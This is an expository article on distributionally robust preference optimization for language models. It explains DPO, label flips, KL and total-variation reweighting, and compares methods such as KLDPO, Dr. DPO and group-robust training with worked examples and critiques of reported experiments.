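# Distributionally robust preference optimization by reweighting comparison pairs

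## Preference losses, wrong labels and reweighted data

After pre-training a language model, developers use preference optimization to steer what it writes. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and labels one as better, and the developers fit the model to many thousands of these labels. Some labels are wrong because annotators get tired, misread, or are swayed by a confident tone. In many datasets the annotator is another language model, which also makes errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite a finding that a 10% increase in reversed labels can lower a model's win rate (how often a judge prefers its answers to a competitor's) by 30%.

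One family of remedies weights comparison pairs unequally in the loss. A researcher defines a set of weightings that are close to equal, picks one by some rule, and trains the model with it. Research groups disagree about the rule, and some upweight the same pairs that others downweight.

### From a comparison to a loss

A preference dataset usually stores only a triple for each comparison: the prompt x, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). It rarely records how strongly the annotator preferred y_w or whether another annotator would have agreed.

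Learning from such triples takes some assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

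Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks each response 50% of the time when the reward gap is 0. When the gap is 2, the annotator picks the higher-reward response 88% of the time, so even an honest annotator picks the lower-reward one 12% of the time.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. They fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) on average over the data. Call the gap inside the brackets the margin, m. It measures how strongly the model prefers the response labelled better, and it is negative when the model disagrees with the label. The loss on one comparison, or pair loss, is then

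ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. RLHF maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting away from a reference model π_ref. For any given reward, the best language model under that penalty has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

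Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a margin that one can read off the language model directly:

m = β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)).

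The DPO loss is the average of ℓ(m) with this margin. The only relevant difference between reward modelling and DPO is therefore how they compute m, so a change to ℓ or its weight carries over from one to the other.

### Reversing a label

Swap the chosen and rejected responses and the margin changes sign. The loss on the swapped pair is

ℓ(−m) = log(1 + e^m) = log(e^m · (e^(−m) + 1)) = ℓ(m) + m.

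Reversing a label thus changes the loss by exactly the margin m. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) states equivalently that when the logistic loss is split into an even and an odd function, the odd part is −m/2. Therefore, combining the losses for a label and its reverse, using coefficients that sum to one, always gives ℓ(m) plus a multiple of m.

Five pairs are enough to see how the various objectives behave:

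| Pair | Margin m | Probability the model gives the label, σ(m) | Loss ℓ(m) | Loss if the label were reversed, ℓ(m) + m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.798 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.798 | 0.598 |
| 5 | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.127 |

The mean loss is 0.777, and pair 5 alone supplies 55% of the total. Pair 5 also has the strongest effect on the model during training. The slope of ℓ at m is −σ(−m), so the push on a pair's margin is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite label, which is 0.88 for pair 5 and 0.05 for pair 1. Plain DPO therefore emphasizes badly fitted pairs even without reweighting. Rafailov and colleagues regard this emphasis as important, because a simpler version of their method without it could make the language model degenerate.

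### How labels go wrong

Whether that emphasis is welcome depends on why pair 5 fits badly, and annotators make more than one kind of error.

The simplest assumption is that flips are uniform, meaning that each label has the same probability of being reversed, called the flip rate ε, whatever the prompt and responses contain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) makes this assumption and requires ε to be below one half. Uniform flips are easy to analyse and to inject into an experiment, but Xu, Ye and colleagues call it ungrounded to assume that errors don't depend on content. They instead predict a separate flip probability for each pair from the length of the responses, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the model) and the model's own rewards.

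A near-tie error is a wrong label on a pair whose responses are almost equally good. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who make such errors by setting the probability of a correct label to σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β here is the annotator's care. Labels are random at β = 0 and approach perfect accuracy as β grows. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale, so the logistic loss already models near-tie errors of exactly this form.

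People do seem to err more often when two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where they had originally called one response only slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%). A fair coin would do at least that well nearly one time in four, but larger samples show the same pattern. In an audit of the HelpSteer3 dataset, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when the other annotators agreed with each other, stronger stated preferences better predicted a held-out annotator's choice. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed substantially more when comparing three systems of clearly different quality than when comparing six, several of which were similar.

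Annotators who favour a stylistic feature, such as length, mislabel many pairs in the same direction, so more data of the same kind does not average the error out. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-rich answers may win even when the information is no better. A model can then learn to exploit this preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a language model trained against a reward model built on English comparisons produced far longer responses than those in the reward model's training data. The paper suggests that the comparisons' lean toward longer responses was the cause.

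A preference for the longer answer is not always an error. In the legal writing that *JudgmentBench* (2026) covers, better answers tend to be longer because they deal with edge cases and finer distinctions. The researchers regenerated the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They still decline to interpret the resulting estimates simply as length bias.

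### A large loss has two explanations

Pair 5 may have a wrong label, or it may have a correct label that the model has not learned yet, for example because the dataset has few examples on the prompt's topic. The loss is 2.127 in either case, so the loss alone does not distinguish the two.

The same problem occurs in ordinary classification. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) built datasets with graded levels of difficulty, then added graded amounts of label noise. Loss rose with both, so a filter that discards high-loss examples can remove hard but correctly labeled examples along with mislabeled ones.

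Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) give a sharper result for preference data in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. If the prior probability of a flipped label is one half, the best possible rule for detecting a flip from a single annotation errs with probability 1/(1 + e^|m|), even when the pair's true margin m is known. The error rate is 12% when |m| is 2 and 45% when |m| is 0.2.

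Assuming even odds that a label is flipped makes flips look easier to detect than they are. Suppose instead that only 10% of labels are flipped and that the model's margin on pair 5 is exactly right. This label would then appear with probability 0.119 if it was recorded correctly and 0.881 if it was flipped. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a 45% chance of a flip, so the label is slightly more likely to be a correct record of a minority preference. In practice the margin comes from a half-trained model, which makes the inference even weaker. Luo and colleagues also show that recovering every flip in a dataset from one annotation per pair takes margins of the order of log n, where n is the number of pairs. Real comparisons rarely have margins that large. For 60,000 pairs log n is 11, and at that margin a Bradley–Terry annotator would pick the worse response about once in 60,000 tries.

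### Reweighting within a limit

Give pair i a weight w_i that is zero or more, and let the n weights sum to one. The training objective becomes Σ w_i ℓ(m_i), and equal weights w_i = 1/n bring back the ordinary average. To limit how far the weights may stray, one needs a measure of distance from equality. The three common ones all average some convex function of the ratio n·w_i, which is 1 for a pair whose weight has not changed. In the form that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give for general distributions, applied here to n weights, they are:

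- Total variation: ½ Σ |w_i − 1/n|, the total amount of weight that moves from some pairs to others.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: Σ w_i log(n·w_i).
- Chi-squared divergence: (1/n) Σ (n·w_i − 1)², which grows fast when a few pairs take most of the weight. Some writers put ½ in front, which halves every radius.

Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 on the five pairs have a total variation distance of 0.2 from equal weights, a KL divergence of 0.139 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.3.

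A divergence ball contains all weightings whose divergence from equal weights is at most a fixed radius ρ. At ρ = 0 it contains only equal weights. Once ρ reaches 1 − 1/n for total variation, log n for KL or n − 1 for chi-squared, it contains every weighting, including those that put all the weight on a single pair. A divergence ball only redistributes weight among the collected comparisons. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with a Wasserstein ball, which lets probability move to nearby points outside the data.

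Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains the model, with parameters θ, against the least favourable weighting in the ball:

min over θ of max over w in the ball of Σ w_i ℓ(m_i(θ)).

The worst-case reweighting shifts weight between pairs to make the average of the model's current losses as large as the radius allows, so it favours badly fitted pairs. The weights above go in that direction, raising the average loss on the five pairs from 0.777 to 1.166. Reversing them, with 0.4 on pair 1 and 0.1 each on pairs 4 and 5, lowers the average to 0.494. The divergences stay the same because only the order of the weights has changed, so any ball that contains one of these weightings contains the other. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum gives the best-case reweighting, which favours well-fitted pairs.

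These two rules come from different concerns. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) starts from the problem of models that do well on average but badly on hard cases or minority groups, which is a reason to give large losses more weight. The best-case rule is closer to robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data. Kuhn and colleagues note that it recovers many of that field's estimators. Pair 5 could represent a neglected minority or be contaminated data, and proposals for preference data differ on this point.

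### Four positions

- Raise the weight of badly fitted pairs by training against the worst-case reweighting, as Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) do with KLDPO in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.
- Lower the weight of badly fitted pairs, which is the effect of Dr. DPO, the method that Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*.
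- Keep every pair's weight fixed and let the adversary change only the probability that one response beats the other, a label-only worst case that Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) call DPO-PRO in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*.
- Do without an adversary, assume a flip rate and write it into the loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues do with rDPO.

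## Raising the weight of badly fitted pairs

A low average loss can hide a group of people whom a model serves badly. Suppose 90% of comparisons come from one kind of user, with an average loss of 0.4, and 10% from another, with an average loss of 1.5. The overall average is 0.51. A change that lowers the majority's loss by 0.1 and raises the minority's by 0.5 brings the average down to 0.47, so ordinary training tends to produce it. But the change looks harmful if the second kind of user becomes common after release.

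Training against the worst-case reweighting discourages such trades, because the adversary can then move weight to the minority. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by John Duchi and Hongseok Namkoong, gives the general argument. One of its motivating examples is speech recognition, which is less accurate for people with minority accents.

### A bound for groups that nobody has labelled

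Let R(θ) be the largest average loss that any weighting in the ball can produce. Then for every weighting w in the ball,

Σ w_i ℓ(m_i(θ)) ≤ R(θ).

This bound follows from the definition of a maximum, and it is useful because developers rarely know which shift will occur. If they minimize R(θ), they get the smallest bound that holds whichever weighting in the ball describes the users.

The average loss within a group that makes up a share α of the pairs is one such weighted average, with weight 1/(αn) on each member and zero on every other pair. The distance of these weights from equal weights is log(1/α) for KL, 1 − α for total variation and 1/α − 1 for chi-squared. A ball of at least that radius contains the weighting for every group of share α or more, so R(θ) bounds the average loss of each such group, even if nobody specifies the groups in advance.

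Covering every group that makes up 10% of the data takes a large radius, 2.30 in KL or 0.9 in total variation. A smaller ball still covers partial shifts. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, for example, a group can grow from 10% of the data to 30%, but the ball gives no direct bound on the average loss within that group.

Another way to build the bound is to use group size directly and average the loss over the worst-fitted share α of the data. Finance calls this average conditional value-at-risk. For the five pairs and α = 0.4, it is the average over pairs 4 and 5, which is 1.46. Duchi and Namkoong point out that conditional value-at-risk equals the highest expected loss of any subpopulation with share at least α. They also study data that mix several populations with different means. As α shrinks, their estimate of the mean approaches the one that minimizes the worst population's loss,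 even though the method has no access to population labels.

Raising the weight of badly fitted pairs increases the average loss when the data distribution does not shift. In one of their simulations, they trained linear classifiers on 100 points and then rotated the true decision boundary. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most robust setting had the lowest after large rotations. They also note that the method is not guaranteed to beat ordinary training on shifts milder than the worst case.

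The bound applies to the labels as annotators recorded them. If a group's loss is high because its labels are wrong, worst-case training puts more weight on fitting those wrong labels.

### The Kullback–Leibler weights

To find the worst-case weights under KL divergence, it is easiest to start with a penalty instead of a hard limit. Write ℓ_i for the loss on pair i. The adversary maximizes

Σ w_i ℓ_i − τ Σ w_i log(n·w_i),

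where the temperature τ is the price of moving away from equal weights. The weights must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to w_i to zero:

ℓ_i − τ(log(n·w_i) + 1) − μ = 0.

Solving for the weight gives n·w_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) · exp(−1 − μ/τ). The second factor is the same for every pair, and the constraint on the sum determines it. Therefore

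w_i = exp(ℓ_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ).

To get the value of the objective at these weights, take logarithms: log(n·w_i) = ℓ_i/τ − log((1/n) Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)). Substituting this into the penalty cancels the loss terms and leaves

τ log((1/n) Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)).

Training minimizes this objective. Its gradient is the weighted average of the gradients on the individual pairs, using the weights just derived, so each training step only needs those weights. The objective approaches the ordinary average loss as τ grows and the largest loss as τ falls towards zero. For large τ, it is roughly the average loss plus the variance of the losses divided by 2τ, so it penalizes uneven fit.

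When τ = 1, the logistic loss gives exp(ℓ(m)) = 1 + e^(−m) = 1/σ(m), so each pair's weight is inversely proportional to the probability that the model gives its label. Pair 5, with a probability of 0.119, goes from a weight of 0.20 to 0.565. Plain DPO already pushes hardest on this pair, and the new weight multiplies that push, so pair 5's share of the total push on the margins rises from 40% to 75%.

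With a hard limit ρ, the weights have the same form, but a multiplier λ takes the place of τ. The worst-case loss is then

min over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log((1/n) Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/λ)).

So each radius corresponds to a temperature, which changes as the losses change during training. For the five pairs, τ = 1 corresponds to a radius of 0.338.

### The total-variation weights

With a total variation constraint, the adversary can find the worst-case weights without calculus. Moving weight δ from pair i to pair j raises the average loss by δ(ℓ_j − ℓ_i) and uses δ of the radius, whichever pairs are involved. The adversary should therefore move weight from the pair with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. Once the lowest pair has no weight left, the adversary moves on to the next lowest, until the radius runs out.

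At ρ = 0.2, this moves all of pair 1's weight to pair 5. The average loss rises from 0.777 to 1.193, slightly above the 1.166 in the earlier example at the same distance. The table compares these weights with the KL weights at three temperatures.

| Pair | Loss | KL, τ = 5 | KL, τ = 1 | KL, τ = 0.5 | Total variation, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.171 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.180 | 0.092 | 0.023 | 0.2 |
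| 3 | 0.598 | 0.191 | 0.122 | 0.041 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.199 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.127 | 0.259 | 0.565 | 0.863 | 0.4 |
| Weighted average loss | | 0.889 | 1.427 | 1.915 | 1.193 |

The KL weights rise smoothly with the loss and never reach zero. Under total variation, pairs with intermediate losses keep their original weight, and the highest-loss pair receives all the weight that the adversary moves. It would receive the same amount whether its loss were 0.9 or 9, as long as it stayed the highest. In a large dataset, a single pair can therefore hold 20% of the weight.

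### What the adversary does to clean labels

Worst-case reweighting changes what the model learns even if no label is wrong. Take two responses with a true reward gap Δ, and suppose that a very large number of Bradley–Terry annotators compare them. A share p = σ(Δ) prefers the first response. If m is the margin that the model gives to the first response, then at τ = 1 the model minimizes

p(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − p)(1 + e^m).

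The derivative is zero where p·e^(−m) = (1 − p)·e^m, so e^(2m) = p/(1 − p) = e^Δ and m = Δ/2. Ordinary DPO would recover the full gap, m = Δ, while the worst-case version recovers half of it because the adversary gives extra weight to the annotators who preferred the second response. For any temperature τ, the same calculation gives m = Δ·τ/(1 + τ).

In DPO the margin is β times a difference of log-ratios, so these smaller margins give the same model as DPO with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ. That factor is 2 at τ = 1 and 21 at τ = 0.05. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model, so low-temperature KL reweighting should do the same. This result assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model and weights computed over the whole dataset. Computing the weights within small batches weakens the effect, since a pair can gain weight only if others in its batch lose weight.

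### KLDPO

KLDPO uses the KL weights with the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues are concerned that preferences differ between regions and demographic groups and change over time, so a model's users may not share the preferences of the people who labelled its training data.

Each step of their algorithm computes the loss on every pair, subtracts the mean loss, divides by τ, exponentiates, and normalizes the results into weights. The algorithm then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the final weights, because it multiplies all of them by the same constant before normalization. The theory uses a ball of radius ρ, but the algorithm uses a fixed τ, which avoids solving for the multiplier λ at every step.

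The same paper also proposes WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein ball, so its adversary moves the data points themselves. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the Wasserstein distance to the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another, which depends on how much sand moves and how far. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss that is larger when the loss changes more sharply with the input.

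#### How much data it needs

Xu and colleagues prove that KLDPO's estimated parameters approach their target at a rate of n^(−1/4), and DPO's at a rate of n^(−1/2). Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for KLDPO and 4 times as much for DPO. Both results assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant. KLDPO's result also requires the features to vary enough under every distribution in the ball.

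The slower rate comes from a step in the proof that converts a gap in loss into a distance in parameters. The proof first shows that the robust loss on the sample is within about n^(−1/2) of the robust loss on the population. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance in parameters, so bounding that distance requires a square root, which gives n^(−1/4). The proof for DPO avoids this step by working with the gradient. Xu and colleagues leave a better rate for the robust methods as an open question.

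The true rate may be better. Duchi and Namkoong show that, under smoothness conditions, estimators of this general type converge at n^(−1/2) once the sample is large enough. In their finite-sample results, however, convergence is slower for some divergences. With a chi-squared ball, the excess worst-case loss falls as n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. With a divergence that grows only as the 1.5th power of the weight ratio, which permits more extreme reweighting, it falls as n^(−1/3). KL grows even more slowly, and their finite-sample theorem does not cover it. In the KLDPO bound, the constant grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

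The two rates also refer to different targets. DPO's rate is for the distance to the parameters that best explain the annotators' choices, while KLDPO's is for the distance to the minimizer of the robust loss, which has smaller margins, as the calculation above showed.

#### Experiments under preference shift

Xu and colleagues ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on preferences for text that expresses fear or anger. An emotion classifier supplied the two rewards, and the training labels came from a mixture of the two with a weight of 0.1 on anger. They then evaluated the models on mixtures with more weight on anger. As the theory predicts, DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, but its score fell substantially as the mixture changed, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed roughly level and overtook it.

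The second set used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on labels that weighted two objectives equally, then scored it on five objectives. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. In one of the three setups, the five included both training objectives, correctness and helpfulness, so the robust methods beat DPO even on the objectives it was trained on. Robustness to shift doesn't explain that result, but it would make sense if DPO had overfitted or moved too far from the reference model.

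The third set has a similar problem. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten responses, used ArmoRM to pick the best and worst, and trained Llama models of three sizes on these pairs. They tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of general ability tests. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, KLDPO scored 0.56 against DPO's 0.48 at 1 billion parameters, 0.74 against 0.55 at 3 billion, and 0.75 against 0.62 at 8 billion. At 8 billion parameters, KLDPO also scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 0.22 against 0.03, but lower on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning, with 0.36 against 0.44.

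The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 on MATH after DPO, which suggests that DPO damaged it. The results include no scores for the models before preference training, so they don't show whether KLDPO taught these skills or preserved them. Preservation seems more likely to me, because the training data were general prompts and low temperatures hold a model close to its reference. For the smallest model, the researchers compared KLDPO against DPO runs of two, four and six epochs, but a comparison against DPO with a larger β would test this explanation more directly.

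The temperatures here were very low, from 0.005 to 0.1. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets e^20, or almost 500 million, times the weight. Unless the losses in a batch are nearly identical, each step then trains on one pair.

### Total variation and a full sweep of the radius

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation and applies it to reward models and reinforcement learning as well as to DPO. It mainly addresses changes in the prompts between training and use.

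At each training step, their algorithm draws a minibatch (a small random sample of pairs), finds the worst-case weights for the current losses within that minibatch, and takes a gradient step with those weights. The researchers find the weights with a general-purpose convex solver, although sorting the losses would give the same answer. Their reward-model runs put 16 pairs on each GPU. In a minibatch of that size, ρ = 0.2 raises the weight of the worst-fitted pair from 0.06 to 0.26 and reduces the weights of the three best-fitted pairs to zero. The worst-fitted pair has a weight of 0.46 at ρ = 0.4 and all the weight at ρ = 1.

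Mandal and colleagues also give a convergence proof, which relies on the worst case within a minibatch being close to the worst case over the whole population. They bound the gap by a multiple of √((4 + log n)/n), where n is now the size of the minibatch. This bound does not hold in general. Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At ρ = 0.2, the population's worst case is 0.2, because the adversary can move that much weight onto the rare pairs. A minibatch of 10,000 contains such a pair only 1% of the time, so its worst case averages about 0.002. The gap is 0.198, but the stated bound allows at most 0.153. The proof mistakenly bounds the L² norm of the weights by their L¹ norm, when the inequality runs the other way. In practice, the minibatch algorithm solves a milder problem than the one in the theory, by an amount that depends on the batch size.

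#### Results for reward models

The researchers trained on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses a higher score. They tested the DPO models on held-out Unified-Feedback data and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. The base model was Gemma 2B, except in one column.

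| ρ | Reward model, RewardBench, five runs | Same, one run | Same, Mistral 7B | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 71.7 | 79.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 72.7 | 77.6 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 73.3 | 78.8 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 74.6 | 69.1 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
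| 0.6 | 56.2 ± 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 ± 5.3 | 73.3 | 63.2 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

In the five-run experiment, the best reward model beats standard training by 0.6 points in average accuracy, about one standard error of the difference. The changes within some categories are larger. At ρ = 0.2, accuracy rises from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning questions and falls from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions. The drop is statistically clearer than the rise, and it is in a category where one might have expected a focus on hard pairs to help.

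At ρ = 0.4 the average falls to 61.0%, and at ρ = 1.0 it is 46.4%, no better than guessing. Mandal and colleagues attribute this to the very large class of shifts that the model must withstand at these radii. The subpopulation bound therefore looks weak. A radius of 0.2 covers only groups that make up at least 80% of the data. Covering groups that make up 60% requires a radius of 0.4, where these reward models have already lost 11 points.

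However, the paper's single-run results for the same base model and dataset show no collapse, with 73.4% at ρ = 1.0. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The large standard errors in the five-run experiment suggest that some runs failed badly while others did not, so the single-run results could have missed the problem by chance, though this would have had to happen at four different radii. On Mistral 7B, scores fall sharply from ρ = 0.4, and no radius beats standard training. The score of a chi-squared version trained on a filtered dataset also rises, from 73.0% to 74.5%, and then drops to 56.5% as the radius grows.

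#### Results for DPO and reinforcement learning

Robust DPO's accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback data, by contrast, rises with every increase in the radius ρ, from 60.9% to 64.5%. On MT-Bench the best radius is 0.4. On HHH-Alignment, small radii make little difference, 0.8 is best, and accuracy falls by almost 5 points at 1.0.

The steady improvement on Unified-Feedback is odd because this test set has the same distribution as the training data, and worst-case training should reduce accuracy somewhat there. Perhaps standard DPO had not finished learning that distribution. The standard reward model reached 76.5% on the same dataset, so there was much left to learn, and extra weight on badly fitted pairs may have sped up the learning. If so, the gain is weak evidence of robustness.

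In the reinforcement learning stage, Mandal and colleagues give more weight to prompts on which the current model gets a low reward. In a single run, RewardBench accuracy was 48.7% with standard training, 52.3% at radius ρ = 0.1, and between 48.8% and 50.2% at larger radii.

Both this study and the KLDPO experiments changed the prompts or the preferences between training and testing, so their gains are evidence about distribution shift. Neither deliberately flipped labels, so the gains don't show how well worst-case reweighting works when annotators make errors.

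### Reweighting known groups

If developers know which group each comparison came from, they can let the adversary reweight groups instead of pairs. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of the worst-off group:

min over θ of max over α of Σ_g α_g L_g(θ).

Here L_g is the average loss in group g, and the group weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. After each sampled comparison, their algorithm multiplies the weight of its group by an exponential of the loss, scaled up for small groups, then normalizes the weights. Groups with high accumulated loss therefore gradually gain weight. All pairs in a group share one weight, so an isolated wrong label cannot greatly increase its pair's weight, as it can in KLDPO.

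Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, they took the most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. They included the country in the prompt and trained Gemma 2B with a squared loss instead of the logistic one. Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on its worst group than the ordinary version, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed. The two groups that gained weight had started with the lowest accuracy. The researchers caution that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and similarly hard to learn, and that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance.

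## Lowering the weight of badly fitted pairs

Wrong labels can do more damage under worst-case training than under ordinary training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *DORO* on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years. They first removed the 1,000 examples that ordinary models fitted worst, out of about 5,000 training examples. Two worst-case methods then trained well and stably on the rest. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training suffered only slightly, but both worst-case methods became much less accurate and less stable.

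By contrast, Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, gives a pair less weight the worse the model fits it.

### The loss and its weights

Wu and colleagues work with the log-likelihood of each label, h = log σ(m), which is the pair loss with its sign changed, h = −ℓ. They choose the weights in a KL ball that maximize Σ w_i h_i. With a penalty in place of the hard limit, and their symbol β′ for the temperature, the weights maximize

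−Σ w_i ℓ_i − β′ Σ w_i log(n·w_i).

KLDPO's adversary maximizes the same expression with +ℓ_i in place of −ℓ_i, so the earlier derivation carries over with that one change:

w_i = exp(−ℓ_i/β′) / Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j/β′).

The maximum is β′ log((1/n) Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j/β′)). This is a kind of average log-likelihood, which training should raise, so Wu and colleagues put a minus sign in front and minimize

−β′ log((1/n) Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j/β′)).

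The worst-case loss under KL was τ log((1/n) Σ_j exp(ℓ_j/τ)). Setting τ = −β′ gives the Dr. DPO loss, so the two differ only in the sign of the temperature. As the temperature shrinks toward zero, the Dr. DPO loss approaches the smallest loss in the data, while the worst-case loss approaches the largest.

For the logistic loss, exp(−ℓ(m)) = σ(m), so a pair's weight is proportional to σ(m)^(1/β′). At the default β′ = 1, the weight is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the label. On the five example pairs, the last pair's weight falls from 0.20 to 0.043.

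| Pair | Loss | Weight, KL worst case, τ = 1 | Weight, Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Weight, Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | Share of push, DPO | Share of push, Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.340 | 0.463 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.092 | 0.261 | 0.273 | 12% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.122 | 0.196 | 0.154 | 20% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 25% | 29% |
| 5 | 2.127 | 0.565 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 40% | 12% |
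| Weighted average loss | | 1.427 | 0.434 | 0.298 | | |

The last two columns give each pair's share of the total push on the margins. The pair loss is still steeper for badly fitted pairs, but the new weight counteracts this. The product of the weight and the slope, σ(m)^(1/β′)·σ(−m), is largest at m = −log β′, which is 0 when β′ = 1. Training therefore acts mostly on pairs the model is undecided about, and affects a pair less as its margin becomes more negative.

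DPO training starts from the reference model, where every margin is 0, so all pairs have equal weight at the first step. After that, pairs whose labels the model fits early gain weight and the rest lose it. This helps if the model learns the correct labels first. But a pair with a correct label on an unusual prompt may lose weight before the model can learn it.

#### What happens to clean labels

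The calculation that gave KLDPO margins smaller than the true reward gap Δ gives Dr. DPO margins that are too large. With unlimited data, a fully flexible model and β′ above 1, the fitted margin is

m = Δ·β′/(β′ − 1).

At β′ = 2, the optimal margin is twice the true gap. At β′ = 1 or below, no finite margin is optimal. Training then pushes the margin up without limit whether 55% or 95% of annotators prefer the response, because the minority's comparisons get less weight as the model fits them worse. Dr. DPO thus behaves like DPO with a smaller β, whereas KLDPO behaves like DPO with a larger one.

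In practice, training stops long before the model reaches such a target. Wu and colleagues trained for one epoch. On data with 40% of labels flipped, the Dr. DPO model's KL divergence from the reference model was 7.96, slightly below DPO's 8.32. Longer training would test the prediction better.

### Why this is a best case

Dr. DPO uses the best-case weighting of the pairs, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimizing against worst-case pairs. Equation 11 maximizes the expected log-likelihood over the ball, which selects the weighting with the lowest loss. The model is then trained to maximize the same quantity. A worst-case objective would instead take the minimum over the weights and train the model to maximize that minimum.

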